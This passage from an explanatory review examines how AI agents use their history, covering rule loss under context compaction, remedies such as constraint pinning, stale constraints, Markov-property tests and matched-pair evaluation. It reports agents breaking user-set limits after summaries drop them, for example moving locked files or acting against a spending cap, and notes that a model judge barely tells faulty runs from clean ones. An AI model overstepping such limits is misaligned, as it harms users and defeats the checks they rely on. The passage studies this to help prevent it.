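The average rise was 50 points for the five local rules and 6 for the four general ones. Models learn in training to refuse many of the actions that the general rules forbid, so they often refuse even without the rule. But they don't learn in training that a particular company has a $100 spending limit, so if that rule disappears from the context, the agent has no reason to refuse an otherwise normal purchase. The small rise for general rules therefore doesn't show that summaries preserve them better.

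This makes it risky to test a compaction method only with obviously dangerous requests. An agent that still refuses to reveal social security numbers may have lost every rule specific to the company that uses it.

Local rules are also easy to leave out because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the summary is written before the next request arrives. A ban on outside email looks irrelevant until someone asks the agent to write to a lawyer. In Chen's experiments, repeated compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

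Violations also depend on where the rule appears. When Chen put the local rules in the system prompt, which the software did not compact, violations did not increase. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. A method that always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, also prevented violations.

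### How often this happens in practice

CONPACT's average retention of 17% is far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions. Part of the gap arises because more than a third of the instructions counted in the coding sessions described features to build, which summaries nearly always kept. Without those, retention there was about 74%. The CONPACT summaries also averaged only about 1/182 of the original length and mostly came from fairly small open models.

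The constraints in CONPACT were also artificial, and many of the histories were several conversations joined together. To check whether this explained the losses, Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, along with the long sessions in which agents had resolved those issues. No method they tested retained more than 28.6% of these constraints, so artificial constraints are not the main reason for the low figures.

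However, agents still chose the compliant response to these natural constraints 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when they saw the constraint again. Many of the constraints may have required things a competent programmer would do anyway. The share of constraints lost can therefore greatly overstate the share broken.

Chen deliberately set a tight limit on summary length. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% with a 300-word limit to 28% with a 15-word limit, so the headline 30% is probably too high for agents with longer summaries. But the problem also occurred with a ready-made summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents. With it, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

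Using models as judges is a smaller concern. GPT-5.4's judgments matched a person's on all 50 summaries that Wang and colleagues checked, and matched Gemini 3.5 Flash's on 98.5% of nearly 2,000. Chen's model judges matched each other less often, but the main violation rates don't depend on them.

The coding sessions averaged about six instructions each. At 81% retention, a summary would keep all six only 28% of the time if each instruction were kept or lost independently. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether agents then broke the missing instructions, so the rate of violations in everyday use remains unknown.

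### Storing rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarising model to keep every standing instruction. On the chat histories, this raised the share of constraints kept from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B, so the summaries still omitted most of them.

Wang and colleagues instead keep constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to the list. After compaction, the scaffold appends the list to the summary. The table compares the two setups, with results averaged over the summarising methods.

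| | Retention, summary alone | Retention, extracted list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. The extractor was least reliable with constraints on actions. It retained 88% of them, so it would miss about one in eight instructions like Yue's. It also reads only the user's messages, so it can't pick up a rule from a company document that the agent opens. And the retention score doesn't penalise it for listing a one-off request as a standing rule.

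Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, stores each rule word for word where compaction can't change it and puts it back into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original context, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. Pinning still worked when the relevant rule was among 15 others.

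But the software can only pin a rule that it can identify and quote. If a user objects to three drafts in a row as too informal, the agent should probably write more formally from then on, but the user may never have stated that rule in a sentence that can be pinned.

Both remedies also rely on the model to follow the text, and the 13 sessions with a restated instruction show that it doesn't always do so. For actions that are hard to undo, it's safer to have the software enforce the rule, for example by blocking the deletion of an email until the user clicks a button. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent could have done the task with permission to read her email but not delete it.

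### When a rule changes

A protected rule can remain in place after the user no longer wants it enforced. Suppose a user says in the morning, "Ask me before deleting anything," and in the afternoon, "From now on, delete newsletters without asking." As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds new constraints and skips duplicates but has no step for removing old ones. The list could then contain both instructions, and the agent would have to work out that the second is an exception to the first.

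Letting any later message cancel a pinned rule would create a different problem because, as Chen points out, a model can't reliably tell a real policy change from other text that claims the same authority. Chen proposes that operators change rules through a separate, trusted channel.

Agents may not check whether an old rule still applies, even when they can. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short memories from earlier work. One was that a certain kind of discount had driven customers away and the company must not use it again. A newer record withdrew this rule, but the memory did not include the withdrawal. Before deciding, the agent could look up the sources of two of the memories.

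When the memory stated the rule, agents looked up its source in only about one run in five, so 75% to 77% of their decisions followed the withdrawn rule. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show them the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions in the main experiment followed that record. Agents that could look up four sources checked the right one 89% of the time. In a related test with two lookups, a one-sentence instruction to prioritise memories that state a limit removed nearly all errors.

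The scenario made the once-forbidden discount the tempting choice, and it doesn't show how often stored rules go out of date in practice. It does suggest storing each rule with its date and source, and telling agents to check the rule before relying on it.

A long list of rules may take up too much of the context. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) argues that if the applicable rules don't fit, the system should stop instead of silently shortening or dropping them. It also requires each rule to stay tied to the same person, object and action, so that permission to delete one folder isn't treated as permission to delete another.

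## How to test whether an agent uses the past correctly

A tester can learn little from an average score about how an agent uses its history. A driving policy can score well by copying its last action, and a treatment policy can look good in off-policy evaluation and then do badly on simulated patients. A tester can learn more by checking, in order, whether the past matters for the task, whether the agent responds to it, whether the agent ignores the parts that should make no difference, and whether its mistakes matter in use.

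### Does the past matter here?

If a snapshot is enough for the task, the other tests are unnecessary. Researchers have several ways to check this from recorded data.

Mysore's *Markov Violation Score* measures how much earlier observations improve a prediction of the next one. It starts by predicting the next observation from the current observation and action alone, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For example, the two patients whose pressure is now 62, one after a fall and one after a rise, might have next readings of 55 and 67. The forest receives the same 62 for both, so it might predict 61 for both, which is 6 too high for the first patient and 6 too low for the second.

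Two ridge regressions, a kind of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, then try to predict the forest's errors. One receives only the current observation and action. The other also receives the two previous observations and actions. With $E$ for the mean squared error on later data that neither regression used in training, the score is

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{E_{\text{current}} - E_{\text{history}}}{E_{\text{current}}},$$

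and negative results count as zero. In the example, the error without history is $6^2 = 36$. If the earlier readings lower it to 9, the score is 0.75.

The forest is meant to remove anything that depends on the present in a complicated way. Without it, a linear model might use past observations only to approximate a curved relationship with the present, and the score would make history seem necessary when it isn't.

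The score worked well on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When the agent observed positions and speeds, the score was 0.00 and a memoryless policy earned 500 points. When Mysore hid the speeds, the score rose to 0.42 and the memoryless policy earned 43 points. With the speeds still hidden, a policy that received the last three observations earned 500.

It was much less reliable with noisy sensors. Mysore added errors to the observations, with each error carrying over a share of the previous one, and expected the score to rise with that share. Across 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score rose in seven, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Two other detection methods did worse on the same kind of data. The score rose in three combinations for one method and in none for the other.

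Mysore attributes the falling scores to the forest learning the pattern in the noise, which left nothing for the regressions to find, especially in tasks with few measurements. The number of measurements can't be the whole reason, because the score rose on CartPole, which has four, and fell for one algorithm on a walking robot with 17. The falling scores may also be partly correct, because more carry-over in the errors doesn't necessarily make history more valuable. Even when errors don't carry over, history is useful because an agent can average several readings to cancel them out. And if errors with a lot of carry-over are much larger than the signal, the current reading already contains most of the information that could help predict the next one.

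A low score can be misleading for other reasons too. The regressions detect only linear effects and include only the previous two steps, so they would miss the effect of an instruction given an hour earlier. The score also depends on which policy collected the data. When the speeds were hidden on CartPole, the score was 0.42 with data from a trained policy but 0.002 with data from a random one.

Shi and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether the Markov property holds. One model predicts the next observation from the current one, and a second estimates the previous observation from the current one. If a patient's pressure is falling, the forward prediction tends to be too high and the backward estimate too low, and the reverse happens if it is rising. The two models' errors are then related, which would not happen if the Markov property held, so the test rejects it. The test compares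 the errors on 100 random transformations of the data to catch changes in the spread of the readings as well as in their average.

A researcher can repeat the test, adding one past step to the state each time, and stop when the test no longer rejects. On the diabetes records, this led to the four-hour state described in the opening section. The p-value at four hours was 0.068, above the threshold of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.10, the search would have continued to five hours.

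The test can also miss real violations. In simulations of the tiger problem, where no fixed number of past sounds gives a Markov state, it rejected the Markov hypothesis well over half the time in almost all settings at the 10% level, but not always. Its guarantees assume that whoever chose the recorded actions looked only at the current state, which isn't true of doctors who respond to a trend.

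Both methods test for anything that history helps to predict, even if it has no effect on reward. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) instead compares two estimates of value. The first comes from TD(0), which treats every observation as a Markov state. The second, the Monte Carlo estimate, is the average return that followed each observation. Raising the parameter lambda from 0 to 1 turns the first method into the second.

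In the earlier example from Singh and colleagues, two starting points lead to midpoints that look alike, but only the first leads to a reward of 2. If both starts are equally common and there is no discounting, the Monte Carlo estimates for the two starting points are 2 and 0. TD(0) estimates 1 for both, because it averages the values of the two midpoints. The gap between the Monte Carlo and TD(0) estimates, called the *lambda discrepancy*, shows that the midpoints are aliased.

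Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero whenever the observations are Markov, and that if it is non-zero for one policy, it is non-zero for almost all of them. A tester therefore doesn't have to search for a special policy. But in a few environments the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the agent needs memory. In one, the agent sees two colours in a row and must then go up if they match and down otherwise. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so the average return after each is zero and the two estimates agree. Giving the agent one bit of memory with random update rules almost always produced a discrepancy.

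The discrepancy is only as reliable as the value estimates, which can differ because training hasn't finished. Even then, it is useful for training. Allen and colleagues trained recurrent agents to reduce it, and these agents did better on four difficult memory tasks than recurrent agents trained on reward alone.

None of these methods shows whether history changes the best action. The most direct way to check is to run the same kind of agent with and without history, as Mysore did on CartPole. A language model doesn't need retraining for this test, because the tester can delete the earlier turns.

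In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested fast models with and without the history. These models pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In household tasks where the agent had to remember an earlier observation, removing the history cut the accuracy of Jev, the decision model that struggled to notice outdated summaries, from 87% to 14%. In BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, Jev's accuracy fell only from 73% to 70%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 76% to 80%. A good score on BabyAI is therefore not evidence that an agent uses its history well.

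### Does the agent respond to the past?

A *matched pair* is two test cases with the same current observation but different pasts. Testing whether an agent responds to the past requires pairs in which the right action also differs. One case could be the patient whose pressure fell to 62 and the other the patient whose pressure rose to 62, with every other current measurement the same. The agent passes only if it gets both cases right. A snapshot agent with a fixed policy fails every such pair because it takes the same action in both cases.

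Some experiments in earlier sections work similarly, such as those that replace a car's past frames with copies of the current one or restore a lost rule to an agent's summary.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built matched pairs of cases for language-model agents. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file and must not touch a locked one. It learns at the start which files are locked. Later, it gets a message that the lock on one file has switched, but the message doesn't include whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work that out from whether the file was locked at the start, which is the only difference between the two cases in a pair. The table shows the number of pairs in which each model moved the file.

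| Model | Moved the file when it was locked (a violation) | Moved the file when it was unlocked (useful) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning (122 pairs) | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 4 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning (303 pairs) | 98 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 7 | 12 |

Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked, as if the lock had never switched. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it more often when it was unlocked, while Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved it in either case. Qwen3.5-9B therefore avoided most violations but showed little sign of distinguishing the files it could move from those it couldn't. A test that counted only violations would have missed this. Both models are small, so larger ones may do much better.

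When an agent fails a pair, the tester also has to find out whether it lost the relevant fact or had it but didn't act on it. Li and colleagues asked each model factual questions about the same history, separately from its choice of action. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly.

The questions may have missed a fact that the decision required, so Li and colleagues also created situations where the answers fully determined the right action. Jev answered nearly all the questions correctly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts, but only 79% of the time when given the history instead. Adding its own answers to the history raised this to 97%. Keeping more of the past would not have helped Jev here, because its context already contained the facts.

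Sometimes an agent can't tell from its history what to do and should check the current state before acting. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests this with pairs of worlds in which the agent has the same history. For example, the agent might have tried to pay a bill and received an unclear reply. The payment went through in one world but not in the other. Trying again would pay the bill twice in the first world, and stopping would leave it unpaid in the second. Checking whether the payment went through lets the agent act correctly in both.

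### Does the agent ignore what it should?

An agent that reacts to every difference in its history could pass many of these tests, so testers also need pairs in which the pasts differ but the right action is the same. For instance, different nurses might have recorded the same sequence of pressure readings for two patients.

Suppose a test has 100 *relevant pairs*, in which the right action differs between the two cases, and 100 *irrelevant pairs*, in which it is the same. The agent chooses between two actions. A snapshot agent gets one case right in every relevant pair and, we assume, both cases right in every irrelevant pair. A second agent uses history. It gets both cases right in 80 relevant pairs, but in the other 20 it reads the trend backwards and gets both wrong. It gets both cases right in 40 irrelevant pairs, but in the other 60 it changes its action needlessly and gets one case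 wrong.

| | Snapshot agent | Agent with history |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pairs with both cases right | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Irrelevant pairs with the same action in both cases | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct actions in all 400 cases | 300 (75%) | 300 (75%) |

The two agents have the same average accuracy, although one never uses the past and the other often reacts to things that don't matter. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If only 10% of the cases came from relevant pairs, the snapshot agent would score 95% and the agent with history 71%. An ordinary set of hospital records may well have a mix like this, since most decisions don't depend on a trend. If we then chose the agent with the best average, we would pick the one that ignores the past.

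With 100 pairs, a result of 80% is uncertain by plus or minus about 8 percentage points, and by more if several pairs come from the same patient. A tester should also run some identical cases twice. When Li and colleagues repeated part of their test on Jev five days later, about 4% of its choices changed on identical input. If an agent like this changes its action in 4% of irrelevant pairs, the differences in the past may not be the cause.

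Li and colleagues made both relevant and irrelevant edits, but to the latest observation instead of an earlier one. In household tasks, three models changed their action after 91% to 96% of relevant edits, and Jev did so after 71%. All four kept their action after roughly 90% or more of irrelevant edits. OpenAI Decisions, a hosted model of the same kind, changed its action after 64% of relevant edits but also after 20% of irrelevant ones.

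The models did worse when an edit to a customer's record meant company policy required a different action. Four models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action after only 22% to 57% of these edits.

A tester who uses a language model to find faulty runs needs a similar comparison. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs and asked a model to judge them. The judge flagged 45% of the faults that left the final outcome intact, but it also flagged about 40% of the original runs, so it could hardly tell these faulty runs from clean ones.

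A later event can also make past information irrelevant. In another of Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message that the lock had switched. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when its notes weren't in the context. With both reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21 cases. Many of these remaining errors may have come from confusing the new message with an earlier one about the same file. In a fresh run, labelling each message with its position in the sequence reduced errors from 26 to 13.

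It isn't always obvious which differences are irrelevant. *Network effects* make a choice more valuable when more people make it, as with a messaging app. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) put language-model agents in a game with network effects and found that history strongly influenced their choices, although standard economic theory treats history as irrelevant there. But if the other players also look at past rounds, an agent that ignores those rounds could do worse.

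*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removed past results from the prompt of an agent that searched for promising candidates, though the agent could still learn from those results through a statistical tool. The agent then explored more widely, but its performance did not consistently improve. Staying close to earlier successes may help when the best candidates resemble each other. A tester who finds that the past influences an agent therefore has to know the task to decide whether that influence is a fault.

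### Do the mistakes matter in use?

Matched pairs test one decision at a time, so a tester needs a closed-loop test to find out how mistakes build up over a whole task.

Mouseli and Moayedi ran such a test with tasks of eight turns. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder broke the lock rule. With reasoning, about 2% did, and keeping the reasoning from earlier turns in the context made no clear difference. Over sixteen turns, however, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. A designer who tested only short tasks might have discarded this reasoning even though it helps in longer ones.

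Testers also need to know how serious each mistake is. Li and colleagues worked out how each wrong choice would have affected the rest of the task. In the household tasks, 86% to 90% of wrong choices added at most one step. In a cooking game, 20% of the wrong choices that followed a factual error could not be undone, compared with only 6% of those made with every fact right.

Testers should report separately how the agent performs when the situation is changing fast, as in the study that grouped sepsis patients by the change in their NEWS2 score. They should also report how it performs around the moments when the right action changes. Suppose the right dose changes once in a 48-hour stay and the agent makes the change two hours late. It is right 96% of the time, but the two hours it gets wrong could be the most dangerous of the stay. Testers can record how late each switch came, how many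 the agent missed, and how often it switched without a reason.

Off-policy estimates can be misleading for treatment policies, so doctors can help by reviewing what the policy would do. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure for this and applied it to their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician, which they built from 20,090 intensive-care admissions.

They looked for suspicious cases, where either the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave or its model of patients predicted a far better outcome than the one that occurred. For each chosen patient, they simulated five possible courses under the policy and compared them with the real vital signs, treatments and medical notes.

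One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had given her fluids and vasopressors soon after the operation and had already reduced or stopped them. The policy recommended restarting both at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. The records contained only six cases where doctors had chosen this treatment for patients in the same state, and all six patients had survived. With the most common treatment, 148 had survived and 13 had died, a survival rate of 92%. If the aggressive treatment had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The model had rated the aggressive treatment as better based on a result that could easily be due to chance.

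The other patient died, but all five simulated courses ended in survival. His notes showed advanced lung cancer, which fluids and vasopressors can't cure. The model may have lacked this information.

Ji and colleagues then checked whether the faults they had noticed were common. In the real data, 4.9% of the patients who left intensive care and survived were still on vasopressors in their last time step, compared with 52.8% in the simulations. The model also discharged patients too early. The data preparation had cut long records off after 20 steps and treated the cut as the end of the stay. Without information about how long a patient had been there, the model couldn't distinguish the 20th step from an earlier one, so it learned that a critically ill patient might leave at any time. This is another case of aliasing.

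A review like this is good at finding faults but can't show how often they occur, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases. It also can't show what would have happened to a patient under the policy. A doctor who knows that the patient died may judge a recommendation more harshly than one who doesn't.

### Why good tests are hard to build

A tester who changes a patient's past but keeps the current readings fixed may create a patient who couldn't exist. Blood pressure that has fallen from 85 to 62 in three hours often comes with a faster pulse and less urine, but a matched pair has to keep the current pulse and urine output the same. If the agent fails, it may be reacting to this contradiction rather than misusing the past. The tester could instead look for real patients with similar current readings and different pasts, but they will differ in other ways too. A realistic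 simulator can produce two consistent histories that end in the same observation. Text is easier to edit, but later messages may still refer to the sentence the tester changed.

Someone also has to decide which action is right. Software can calculate this in a simulator, but the scoring can still be too strict. Li and colleagues found that 5% to 42% of the choices they had scored as wrong, depending on the model and the simulator, were as good as the best alternative. For patient cases, several doctors could judge each case without seeing its partner or the outcome, and the tester could drop pairs on which the doctors disagree. The remaining pairs would have more reliable answers but would probably also be the easiest.

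The past may predict an outcome only because it reveals a hidden cause. For example, an earlier order for a chest scan might have alerted an agent to the second patient's cancer. The order suggests that a doctor suspected something, though the scan itself doesn't make anyone more likely to die. If two cases differ only in whether a scan was ordered, the agent should probably treat them differently in a hospital that scans only suspicious cases, but not in one that scans everybody. A test of the Markov property can't settle whether the agent should treat them differently, because it shows that the past helps with prediction but not why. Testing the agent on records from hospitals with different scanning habits would help check whether it makes this distinction.

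Finally, an agent may do better with a history for reasons unrelated to what the history contains. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that receive material from earlier tasks, either as full records or as short written lessons. On web tasks, agents with only the lessons did worse when the researchers removed them, but replacing the lessons with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made little difference. The agents seemed to benefit from having some text in that place, whatever it said. With full records, by contrast, success fell clearly in most tasks when the researchers emptied the records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks.

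A tester who only deletes an agent's history could wrongly conclude that the agent uses it. It is safer to also give the agent the history of a different case. If the agent does just as well with that history, the content of its own probably didn't matter.
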